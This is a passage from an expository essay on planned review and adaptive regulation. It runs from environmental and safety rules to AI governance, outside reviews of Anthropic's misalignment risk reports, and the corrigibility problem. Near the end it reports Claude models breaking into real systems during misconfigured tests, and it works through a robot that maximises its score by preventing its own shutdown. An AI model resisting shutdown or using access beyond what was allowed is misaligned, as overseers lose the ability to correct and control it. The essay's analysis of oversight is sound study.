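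An organisation can also repair the part that failed without improving how it learns. Oye gives the space shuttle as an example. After the Challenger accident, NASA fixed the faulty seals in its booster rockets. The National Academy of Sciences advised it to also keep testing for new dangers under changing conditions, but NASA chose simpler static tests. It lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. By contrast, after the flood of 1953, the Dutch government repaired the dikes and set up continuing reviews of their safety.

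Accident investigation suits aviation because a crash is obvious, leaves wreckage and almost always has causes that experts can identify. With air pollution, there is no such event to investigate. A fatal heart attack after years of breathing fine particles looks like any other, so only a comparison of large groups can reveal the effect of the pollution.

No schedule or visible disaster prompted a review of trans fats, a kind of fat common in margarine and baked food. In 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classed them as generally safe. A large study of nurses linked them to heart disease in 1993, but the FDA did not require food labels to list them until the following decade and did not declare them unsafe until 2013. Oye estimates that the delay caused 7,000 to 30,000 extra deaths a year.

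### What a fixed schedule costs when use is growing

A scheduled review can come at a bad time. Suppose that the number of people using a new kind of scooter doubles every year and that the government reviews its safety every four years. Six months after a review, doctors find that the scooter damages riders' wrists. The next review is three and a half years away, and the government then takes two years to reach a decision. By that time use has grown by a factor of:

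2^(3.5 + 2) = 2^5.5 ≈ 45

If the doctors' evidence had started the review at once, use would have grown only fourfold (2^2). With 10,000 riders when the harm became visible, the government's decision would affect 40,000 people instead of about 450,000. Shops, repairers and commuters would also have had less time to grow dependent on the scooter, so a remedy would probably be cheaper.

| Arrangement | Wait for a review | Time to decide | Growth in use |
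|---|---|---|---|
| Review every four years | 3.5 years | 2 years | 45-fold |
| Review every four years, faster decision | 3.5 years | 1 year | 23-fold |
| Review every year | 0.5 years | 2 years | 5.7-fold |
| Evidence starts the review | None | 2 years | 4-fold |
| Evidence starts the review, faster decision | None | 1 year | 2-fold |

The example assumes unlucky timing. If the harm had become visible a month before a review, the wait would have been only a month. Averaged over all the dates on which the harm could have become visible, growth under the four-year schedule is about 22-fold.

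The result depends heavily on how fast use is growing. If use grew by 5% a year, it would rise by 31% before a decision under the unlucky schedule and by 10% if the evidence triggered the review. So scheduled review is reasonable for an established source of harm such as soot, but a poor safeguard for anything that spreads as quickly as the scooter, as some AI systems have.

Starting a review when evidence appears requires somebody to look for the evidence and officials to agree beforehand on how much is enough. If the threshold is too low, false alarms will use up the staff needed for real ones. If it is too high, people who profit from the technology can argue for years that it hasn't been met, as the makers of leaded petrol did. A fixed date at least makes someone ask whether the rule should change. Governments can use both methods, as the Clean Air Act does by requiring a review every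 five years and allowing earlier action.

### What auditors found, and what a count leaves out

A 2007 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered many more reviews than McCray and his co-authors did. It counted more than 1,300 reviews by nine agencies between 2001 and 2006. The agencies said that reviews they chose to do led to further action more often than reviews the law required. They also complained that they lacked the staff, time and data to review rules well.

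A second GAO report, in 2014, had far more encouraging results, though they probably reflect how agencies chose the rules more than how well they examined them. Agencies had completed about 250 reviews under orders from President Obama, and in more than 90% of them they decided to revise, clarify or remove part of a rule. The agencies had largely picked the rules themselves, and an official who already wants to rewrite a rule has a good reason to put it on the list.

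A review clause in a European Union law requires the European Commission to report by a certain date on how the law is working. The European Court of Auditors found in 2018 that such clauses had become common but that the institutions had no shared definitions for them, so it was often unclear what the Commission had to produce. The Commission usually followed up its own reviews, but the European Parliament and the Council, which would have to pass any change to the law, rarely responded to them directly.

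These counts don't measure how good the reviews were. A review can test a rule rigorously and rightly leave it alone, or change it for a bad reason. EPA's 2020 decision on particulates came from a full scientific review and changed nothing, while its 2024 decision came from a shorter, unscheduled review and lowered the limit. The 2024 review had newer evidence and the support of a united committee. An auditor would have to judge the studies to say which review was better. It would also help to know what evidence would have changed the reviewers' minds, but agencies seldom write that down in advance.

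### Rules that expire

Legislators can put more pressure on themselves to review a law or rule by adding a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless somebody renews it. Under an ordinary review, it stays in place if nobody acts. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a report on a conference, recommends sunset clauses where important knowledge is missing, because they force people to reconsider.

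The threat of expiry draws attention to a rule but doesn't produce evidence about it. IRGC warns that the push to do research is often the weakest part of adaptive systems, even in EPA's air quality programme. Expiry can also do damage. The US Congress let a tax credit for wind power lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003. Each time, new wind power construction fell by more than 70% the following year, although Congress later restored the credit. Colorado set expiry dates for state agencies by law in 1976, and more than thirty other states soon did the same. Several later gave up the practice, partly because the reviews took a great deal of work and closed few important agencies.

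The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. People lose protection if a safety rule lapses because legislators are busy, whereas a seller whose permit is expiring has to make the case for renewal. That gives the seller a strong reason to supply evidence, though perhaps not unfavourable evidence. The European Union licenses pesticides in this way. But once people depend on a product, its expiry date may do little more than prompt another review. When EU agencies had not finished assessing the weedkiller glyphosate before its licence was due to run out in December 2022, the Commission extended the licence for a year, then renewed it until 2033. Farmers had come to rely on glyphosate, so letting the licence lapse over a late report would have been hard to defend.

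### Why agencies leave old rules alone

Lack of evidence is an obstacle to review, and it arises partly because settled rules discourage research. McCray and colleagues observe that agencies present a new rule as definitive even when it rests on a best guess. Researchers and their funders then have little reason to study a question that officials regard as closed. A planned review gives them a reason to study it, which may be the greatest benefit of planning one.

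Agencies sometimes avoid evidence they could easily get. Oye compares testing for mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in the United States and Japan. Japan tested every animal and found 20 cases, while the United States tested 0.05% and found two. When American government scientists recommended further tests on one suspect sample, senior officials declined, partly because they feared that more testing would undermine confidence in their methods. The sample later tested positive.

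Funding for reviews can also run out. The panels that set human nutrition guidelines used to revise them about every five years, with steady funding from the National Institutes of Health. That funding ended in 1995. A review of vitamin D and calcium in 2008 needed nine sponsoring agencies, two of them Canadian. Agency officials told McCray and colleagues that they could barely afford to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones.

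Even a well-funded reviewer may lack the power to change anything. All five programmes in the survey separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide what to do about it. This protects the science from political pressure, but it also lets decision-makers ignore the science. Ecologists have met the same difficulty in field trials designed to help managers learn. Evidence may also concern a different rule from the one under review. By the early 1990s, researchers could see that cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations would save lives, because the gas turns into fine particles in the air. But the government had capped it to prevent acid rain, and took more than a decade to prepare much deeper cuts. Oye reports that by then it expected the benefits to be about forty times the cost.

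Finally, people come to have a stake in keeping existing rules as they are. Firms that have survived under a rule are usually well adapted to it and fear that any revision will make it stricter. Regulators don't want to admit that the reasons for a hard-won rule have weakened. McCray and colleagues suspect that even groups that campaign for public health worry about review, because they might have to fight richer opponents again and again. This may be why Congress or other outsiders, rather than the agencies themselves, set up the strongest programmes in the survey.

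A rule can sometimes be designed so that some companies benefit when it changes. Under the acid rain programme, companies could save unused emission permits. The saved permits would become more valuable if the government later issued fewer, so their owners stood to gain from a stricter limit.

### The case for stable rules

People who resist revision often have a good point. Suppose a factory spends £10 million on a filter that should last twenty years, and after five years a new rule requires a different one. The factory loses fifteen years of use, worth £7.5 million if the value is spread evenly. An owner who expects this may put off buying the first filter, and so delay complying with the existing rule. Enforcing a rule is also harder, and perhaps less fair, if everyone expects the government to relax it soon.

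But a stable rule can preserve an outdated guess. When engineers understood metal casting poorly, regulators required manufacturers to add extra metal to cast parts for safety. IRGC reports that engineers now understand casting well enough not to need the extra metal, but the requirement remains. Speakers at the conference worried that regulators might impose the same requirement on 3D-printed metal parts, which would remove much of the benefit of the new method.

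McCray and colleagues suggest using planned adaptation only where important facts are uncertain or a great deal is at stake. This seems sensible, because few people would benefit from reviewing a settled rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, every five years. A government that plans to revise a rule can reduce the disruption by announcing the date and the kind of evidence it will consider, and by giving owners of existing equipment time to adjust.

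Announcing a review date does not guarantee that changes to rules will be predictable, however. In 2012 the American government set fuel economy targets for cars up to 2025 and promised a review partway through, so that carmakers would know when the targets might change. The EPA finished its part early, in January 2017, and confirmed the targets. The next administration withdrew that decision in 2018 and weakened the targets in 2020.

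## Field trials of adaptive management: what happens when learning is planned

A review can only use evidence that somebody has collected, and an agency that applies one rule everywhere learns little about what a different rule would do. In the 1970s the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters suggested that managers of fisheries, forests and rivers could get this evidence by treating their policies as experiments. They called the method adaptive management. It resembles planned adaptation in regulation, except that managers produce much of the evidence by changing the policy.

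### Treating a policy as an experiment

*Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) describes how adaptive management works. Scientists and managers first build models of a river or fishery, based on rival explanations of its behavior. They use the models to discard policies that could not do much good and to find out which gaps in knowledge affect the choice of policy. They then try a policy for which the models predict different results, measure what happens, and use the results to revise both the models and the policy.

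The lake trout of the Great Lakes show why managers have to vary the policy. The trout collapsed after fishing and an invading parasite, the sea lamprey, had both increased sharply at about the same time, so old records cannot show which did more damage. More years of counting trout would not help if both stayed high. To separate their effects, managers would have to reduce one and leave the other alone.

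Lee (1999) notes in *Appraising Adaptive Management* that Walters and Holling called this experimental approach "active" adaptive management. In the passive kind, managers follow the policy that looks best, monitor the results and improve their model as they go. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) point out in *Adaptive management of biological systems* that the passive kind is often cheaper, and is the sensible choice when more knowledge would hardly improve the results.

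Duck hunting in the United States is one of the longest-running examples. Since 1995 the federal government has used competing population models to help set the hunting rules each year, according to Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*. The models differ partly over whether the ducks that hunters shoot would have died that year anyway. Each model has a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one, and scientists update the weights after every count:

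new weight = (old weight × L) / (sum of old weight × L over all the models)

*L* is the probability of the count if the model is right. Suppose that after a long hunting season one model predicts 7 million ducks and another predicts 8 million. Both start with a weight of 50%, and the typical error is half a million. If scientists count 7.2 million ducks, the first model's weight rises to 77%. After a short season, the models might predict 8.0 and 8.2 million. Even a count of 8.0 million would raise the first model's weight only to 52%. Managers who always choose short seasons could count ducks carefully for many years and still not know which model is right.

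### How often managers have done it

Over twenty years, Walters took part in 25 attempts to plan adaptive management. Seven led to fairly large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed, with adequate controls and repetition. In two other cases, nobody could think of a practical experiment. The rest either ended without a result or got stuck refining their models.

Those were one man's projects, so Westgate and colleagues looked more widely. In October 2011 they searched a large database of journal articles for the term "adaptive management", kept the articles on ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation, and applied stricter and stricter tests:

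| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles in the relevant fields | 1,336 |
| Articles that strongly emphasised adaptive management | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared their results with a model | 13 |

Their abstract instead describes the last 13 as the projects with published monitoring data. Most of the 13 lasted ten years or less. Adaptive management may be more common than the table shows, because the search missed work that agencies never published or published in other languages, and another 58 articles described projects that were just starting. Still, there were many more plans than experiments in both counts.

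In 2023, Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on wildlife and counted the obstacles they mentioned (*Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*). Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% arose within the management process, such as vague goals or a lack of money and trained staff. Another 14% came from laws and institutions, and 13% from the ecosystem itself. These figures measure how often researchers mention an obstacle, which may differ from how much trouble it causes. For example, the barnacle goose has become the most abundant goose in Europe, but European law protects it so firmly that managers cannot set a goal of reducing its numbers, and more money for monitoring would not change that.

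### Why experiments stall

Walters thought many managers keep improving their models because they hope to avoid an experiment. He doubted this would work, since several models can fit past data equally well and still predict different results from a new policy.

Managers also object to the cost of experiments. Nuclear power stations on the Hudson River in New York were drawing in fish larvae with their cooling water. Refuelling the stations at the same time every second year would have let scientists compare good and bad years for larvae, at a cost of several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers instead, which could have cost $1 billion. By Walters's reasoning, a 10% chance of having to build the towers was already an expected cost of $100 million. The experiment would save that money only if it showed that the towers were unnecessary, so an owner who feared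 it would show they were needed had reason to avoid the experiment.

Some experiments are too risky. To find out whether fishing or the environment causes Pacific halibut numbers to rise and fall, managers would have to keep fishing heavily while the stock was falling. Others stall because people disagree about goals. Environmental groups in Australia bitterly opposed an experiment on how fishing affects the Great Barrier Reef because they wanted more of the reef closed to fishing. Walters also accused scientists and managers of protecting their existing research programmes and methods.

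### Artificial floods in the Grand Canyon

One of the 13 projects that Westgate and colleagues identified is at Glen Canyon Dam, just upstream of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. The dam holds back about 95% of the Colorado River's sediment (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Geologists: Artificial Grand Canyon floods are bringing back Colorado River sandbars*, 2015). It also ended the spring floods that used to rebuild the sandbars downstream. By 1974, scientists had found that the sandbars were eroding (Eos, *Building Sandbars in the Grand Canyon*). Campers use them as beaches, and young native fish shelter in the still water beside them.

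The government began testing whether artificial floods could rebuild the sandbars. Engineers vary the size, timing and length of the releases, which run between 31,500 and 45,000 cubic feet per second for a few days. USGS's *High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River* puts these floods at about half the size of an average spring flood before the dam. According to EARTH Magazine, the four largest early floods were in 1996, 2004, 2008 and 2012. Scientists measured the sandbars before and after the floods, and also studied fish and insects. They have no second river or dam for comparison, so they judge the results against competing models.

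The 1996 flood lasted a week and came when the riverbed held little new sand, so it took much of its sand from existing sandbars. Later floods followed fresh deliveries of sand from tributaries and worked better. The 2008 flood also affected the food supply for fish. USGS's *Grand Canyon National Park Resources Benefit from 2008 High-Flow Experiment* reports that midges and black flies increased, and that young rainbow trout survived and grew better. That pleased anglers, but trout eat native fish and compete with them for food. Few of the trout moved downstream, where most of the native fish live.

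These results changed how engineers operate the dam. Under rules the Department of the Interior adopted in 2012, they measure the sediment entering from the Paria River, 15 miles below the dam. Once it reaches a set volume, they schedule a flood for the following autumn or spring. After the first three floods under the new rules, USGS's *Rebuilding Sandbars in the Grand Canyon* concluded that frequent floods might reverse the decline of the sandbars.

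Longer experience has been less encouraging. Scientists learned to run better floods, but the dam was still causing erosion. Hazel, Kaplinski and colleagues (2022) found in *Multi-decadal sandbar response to flow management downstream from a large dam* that, at some sandbars, floods could at best replace the sand lost since the previous flood. Grams (2019) explains in *Sandbar deposition caused by high-flow experiments on the Colorado River* that sandbars start eroding as soon as a flood recedes, and that daily changes in the flow to generate electricity speed this up.

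A different problem appeared as Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, shrank. Smallmouth bass live in the lake's warm surface water. When the lake is low, they pass through the turbines, and if the river below is warm enough, they breed there and threaten the humpback chub, a protected native fish. In 2024 and 2025 the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, cooled the river with water from deep in the lake. Officials say this stopped the bass from spawning, although two years of results from one river are not enough to rule out other causes.

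In August 2026 the bureau refused to repeat the cold-water release. Water released from the bottom of the lake bypasses the turbines, and the bureau cited the loss of electricity when supply was already strained, Pineda and Peterson (2026) report in *Officials will not release cool water from a Colorado River reservoir*. The lake was about 23% full after the worst snowpack on record. According to Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, conditions had met the scientific thresholds for releasing water. In November the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, gave notice that it would sue. It complains in *Lawsuit Launched to Protect Threatened Fish in Grand Canyon* (2026) that since 2016 the bureau has studied ways to keep invasive fish from passing through the dam without taking meaningful action.

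The bureau had a serious reason to refuse. It already considered the cold water effective but valued the electricity more, so more research would probably not have changed its mind. The scientists who monitor the river could not overrule it because their agency has no authority to manage the dam, as one of them, Vanderkooi, explains in Fondriest's *A Balancing Act In The Grand Canyon*.

### Dikes with a warning level

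Dutch flood planners attach stronger commitments to their thresholds. According to IRGC, they map several "adaptation pathways", sequences of measures they can switch between as they learn how fast the climate is changing. They start preparing the next measure, such as work on a dike, as soon as monitoring shows that a "signal standard" has been reached. They review the standards every twelve years.

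Since 2017 Dutch law has given each main stretch of dike two standards, a signal and a legal limit. For example, the signal might be a 1 in 3,000 chance of flooding each year, and the limit 1 in 1,000. The local water authority must report when a dike crosses the signal, so that engineers can strengthen it before it crosses the limit. A national programme pays most of the cost. Authorities also restrict building beside many dikes to leave room for widening them. London's long-term plan for the Thames similarly tracks sea level and asks councils to safeguard land for future defences.

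The signal has to come early enough for people to finish the work:

signal level = limit − (rate of change × time needed to respond)

Suppose a dike can cope with a one-metre rise in sea level, the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, and strengthening the dike takes twenty years. Work should start when the sea has risen 80 centimetres. If the sea is rising by 2 centimetres a year, work should start at 60 centimetres. Planners need a reasonable estimate of how fast the sea is rising, but they don't need to know the year in which the dike will become too low. They also have to foresee which remedy to leave room for, as with the school's larger radiators.

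IRGC reports that planners find it particularly hard to tell a real trend from noise. The Netherlands also has advantages that other places lack. It is rich enough to pay for the work and small enough for people to share the cost willingly, and the Dutch largely treat flooding as a technical problem. The Dutch arrangement is too new for anyone to know how well it would work if the sea level rose rapidly.

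A periodic review needs only a date. The duck, dam and dike programmes have much more:

| | Duck hunting | Glen Canyon floods | Dutch dikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival hypotheses | Population models | Models of the river | Scenarios for climate and society |
| Regular monitoring | Duck counts | Surveys of sand and fish | Dike inspections and sea level |
| Threshold | Number of ducks | Sand from the Paria River | Signal standard |
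| Prepared response | Shorter or longer seasons | A flood lasting a few days | Stronger dikes, with land kept free |
| If officials do nothing | Hunting stays closed | No flood takes place | They breach a legal duty |

The last row probably explains much of the difference in how reliably officials respond. Duck hunting is illegal in the United States until the government opens the season, so officials have to decide every year. If officials at Glen Canyon ignore a threshold, the dam keeps running as before.

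### Who benefits from doubt

In 1993 Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters explained why people tend to settle doubts about a fish stock in favour of a larger catch. Fish numbers vary naturally, so the first signs of overfishing look like ordinary variation. In good years owners buy more boats, and in bad years they ask the government to help keep those boats working. The fleet therefore grows more easily than it shrinks, and its owners have the money and political influence to promote the most hopeful estimate of the stock.

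Economists had already explained that crews overfish because other crews would take whatever they left. *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters identified a separate cause, which operates even where laws limit the catch. Monitoring may not correct it either. Walters warns that estimates of fish stocks based on crews' catches tend to be too high, because crews can keep catching plenty by moving to wherever the remaining fish gather. Canadian scientists relied partly on such figures before the cod off Newfoundland collapsed and the government closed the fishery in 1992.

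The three ecologists advised managers to prefer actions that they can reverse and learn from, and that work tolerably well under several hypotheses. This is close to Collingridge's advice, though they gave more weight to learning than he did.

Their argument describes a tendency that depends on who has the burden of proof. Doubt keeps the fleet working if fishing continues until somebody proves harm, but it protects the fish if fishing stays closed until somebody shows that it is safe. The argument also doesn't explain the bureau's decision in 2026, because the bureau favoured hydropower after officials had settled most of the doubt about the cold water.

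### From rivers to markets

Johnson and Pine recommend adaptive management only for recurring decisions where research can reduce the uncertainty and the manager has a fair amount of control. They advise against it where people "don't know what we don't know", or where many decision-makers pursue their own aims. Both conditions are common with new technologies. No single agency controls a product that hundreds of companies sell, whereas one agency can change the flow of the Colorado River.

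Learning from trials can also be too slow. Walters says that animal populations seldom respond fully to a new policy in less than a decade or two, and Månsson and colleagues worry that step-by-step learning may already be too slow for a changing climate. A technology can spread much faster than an animal population responds. If the number of people using a product doubles every year and a government needs three years to respond, it has to start responding at 100,000 users to keep the product below 800,000, and at that point there may be little evidence of harm.

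One advantage of markets over rivers is that they offer many places to compare. There are thousands of cities but only one Grand Canyon. A speaker at IRGC's conference suggested letting American states or European countries try different policies and recording the results. Software companies can go further and test two versions of a product on randomly chosen users within days. But such tests mostly reveal quick effects on individuals, and can miss slow harms and changes that appear only when nearly everyone uses the product. People also carry products across borders, which makes places harder to compare, and they may come to depend on a product during the trial.

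A city that licenses rental scooters for a year at a time is in much the same position as the duck managers. It can allow more scooters in some districts than in others, count the injuries, and set new limits before it renews the licences. A government has much less control over scooters that people buy for themselves, so it has to start any such trial before many people own them.

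## AI systems: scheduled safety reviews and machines that accept correction

An AI company can often change a product while hundreds of millions of people are using it, whereas a government cannot easily change scooters that people already own. Most people use AI models over the internet, and the models run on their developers' computers. Judged only as an artefact, such a model is very easy to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within a few days without users having to do anything.

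Somebody still has to notice the problem and decide to act. Laws and company policies require regular reviews to encourage this. Engineers are also working on corrigibility, so that models will accept people's corrections.

### Who reviews the rules, and how often

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways, and puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has had a framework of its own since 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. All three include some form of review:

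| | Who reviews | How often | Evidence | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Every year for the lists of banned and high-risk uses; every four years for the whole Act | Incident databases, public consultation, advice from member states | A report, and a proposal for change if the Commission thinks one necessary |
| SB 53 | Each developer reviews its own framework; a state department reviews the law's definitions | Every year | The developer's own; for the department, international standards and outside advice | Developers explain important changes; the department advises the legislature |
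| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, sometimes with outside reviewers | Risk reports in February and August 2026 | Tests of its models, monitoring, staff experience | A published judgement of the risk |

The European Commission's *Article 112* page, which lists the Act's review duties, gives a slower timetable for larger questions. The Commission has until August 2028 to decide whether the high-risk list needs whole new areas, and the first review of the entire Act is due a year later. In the meantime, it can add a use to the list without new legislation if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Changing the list of banned practices requires a new law.

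The European Commission published the first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act came into force. Officials had questioned member states, collected 547 consultation responses and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that draws mostly on news stories. About 30% of the incidents looked relevant to one of the two lists. The Commission made a real attempt to gather evidence, which McCray and colleagues did not find in most of the American reviews they examined. However, the newest incidents were almost a year old when the report appeared.

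The Commission thought it too early to change the high-risk list because the duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply, so nobody had seen how well they worked. Chatbots that offer emotional support, which worried one member state and many of the people consulted, show the problem with waiting. The Commission replied that most of these chatbots fit none of the listed uses, that other rules cover some of the danger, and that it would collect more evidence, especially once the high-risk duties apply. But the Act requires reports of serious incidents only from companies that sell high-risk systems and from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. While support chatbots are off the list, a small company that builds one on somebody else's model usually falls into neither group, so some of the evidence for listing them will have to come from elsewhere.

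Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, complain that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to change its list. The Commission has since given a partial answer. It wants a demonstrable risk comparable to those already listed, and novelty or public concern is not enough. Kolt and his co-authors do not think vagueness is always a fault, because nobody can write a rule for every surprise. But vagueness makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a reviewer ignored evidence that should have been sufficient.

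From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, but the law has no equivalent of the Commission's power to change a list. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports give the state more recent evidence than a yearly review would. But California has no counterpart to the board that investigates American air crashes, and nobody is required to reconsider the rules after an incident, however serious.

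### Which revisions tightened the rules

The EU changed the AI Act in July 2026 through an ordinary amendment. It postponed the high-risk duties by sixteen months, to December 2027, for the listed uses, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. But the delay also postpones the experience that the Commission said it needed for a proper review.

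The same amendment tightened the Act by banning apps that make fake nude images of real people, which closed the one clear gap the Commission had found in its review of the list of banned practices. The review probably had little influence on the ban, because Parliament and the Council were already negotiating the amendment when the review was published. Users of the chatbot Grok had made large numbers of sexualised images of women and children around the start of 2026, and the public outcry put far more pressure on legislators than a yearly report could.

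Anthropic also now tells the public more about the dangers of its AI but promises less about what it will do if they are too great. In its original policy, the company promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, complains that the third version dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the complaint and a reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Meanwhile, the company has published much longer accounts of its risks and let outsiders criticize them.

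Amodei's defence uses Collingridge's word for a company's ability to easily change its own safety rules, whereas Collingridge wanted societies to be able to change a technology. A company with that ability can fix a bad rule, but it can also drop a good one just when following it becomes expensive.

SB 53 might have prevented this by making developers keep to their published frameworks, but that requirement also gives them a reason to promise less. According to Calvin, Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. If he is right, California can enforce only the weaker document.

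### How far models advance between reviews

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of the tasks that the model completes about half the time, judged by how long they would take a skilled person. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, it put the doubling time for models since 2023 at a little over four months. Over any interval, the time horizon grows by a factor of:

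2^(interval / doubling time)

| Interval | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, between Anthropic's two risk reports | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year, between yearly reviews in the EU and California | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 16 months, the EU's delay for listed uses | 4.9-fold | 16-fold |
| 4 years, between reviews of the whole AI Act | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

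The last row is a calculation rather than a forecast, since few trends this fast continue for four years. A model that can work eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. But a reviewer who examines a model once a year will find it very different each time. As in the scooter example, a fixed review date is a poor safeguard for anything that changes so quickly.

The measurements are becoming less reliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) had used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Without harder tasks, testers can establish only a minimum level of ability.

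Outside testers also have little time before a release. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and did not try to check whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds. METR (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. This makes sense because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it.

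### What METR's reviews could detect

Anthropic's estimate of the danger from its models has risen slightly. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes "very low". By August 2026 the company called this kind of risk "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe undiscovered faults in their aims, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm.

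Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in the safeguards and the training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

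Doubt about the methods matters because the public learns very little from a low-risk rating if the method behind it is poor. If 100 of 1,000 AI companies are high-risk, a good method might rate only 10 of those as low-risk, along with 855 of the 900 safe companies. About 1% of the 865 companies rated low-risk would then be high-risk. If the method instead missed 60 of the high-risk companies and rated the same 855 safe ones as low-risk, 915 companies would get a low-risk rating. Almost 7% of them would be high-risk, compared with 10% of all companies before any assessment.

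METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic may not last, since models keep becoming more capable. That reason also depends on knowing what models cannot do, which METR finds increasingly hard to measure.

Its reviews have still made a difference. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

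Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests because somebody had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three such incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, the outside reviewer, staff discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

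METR has since obtained better access. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto their risk analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much more non-public information. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

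*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it conceded that the factor might plausibly be above two, and METR calculated from one indicator that it was 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the factor was to two.

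They still cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. The outside warning about July also came almost four months later, roughly how long a model's time horizon takes to double on the faster estimate. By contrast, when a Dutch dike crosses its signal standard, the law requires someone to report it while engineers still have time to act.

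### Why a goal can conflict with a shutdown button

Reviews can tell people that a system needs correcting. Research on machine corrigibility asks whether the system will then cooperate. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) defined the problem in *Corrigibility*. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises their definition as cooperation with corrective interventions, including shutdown and changes to the agent's goals, despite incentives to resist. The original paper asks for four things. The agent should:

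- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report them;
- preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, even if it builds or modifies other systems.

An ordinary goal can give a machine an incentive to resist being stopped. Suppose a warehouse robot gets one point for each box it moves and can move 100 boxes in a day, but there is a 20% chance that the staff will try to stop it after 50. If they can stop it, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. If it could prevent them from stopping it, and doing so took as long as moving two boxes, it would score 98. A robot designed to choose the highest score would therefore prevent them, even though nobody gave it a fear of death or any reward besides points for moving boxes.

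The designer could give the robot points for being stopped, but the amount has to be right. If it got 100 points for a shutdown, it would score 150 on a day when the staff stopped it, so it would have a reason to misbehave until they did. Soares and his co-authors examined a proposal to compensate the agent exactly:

compensation = expected score without a shutdown − expected score with one

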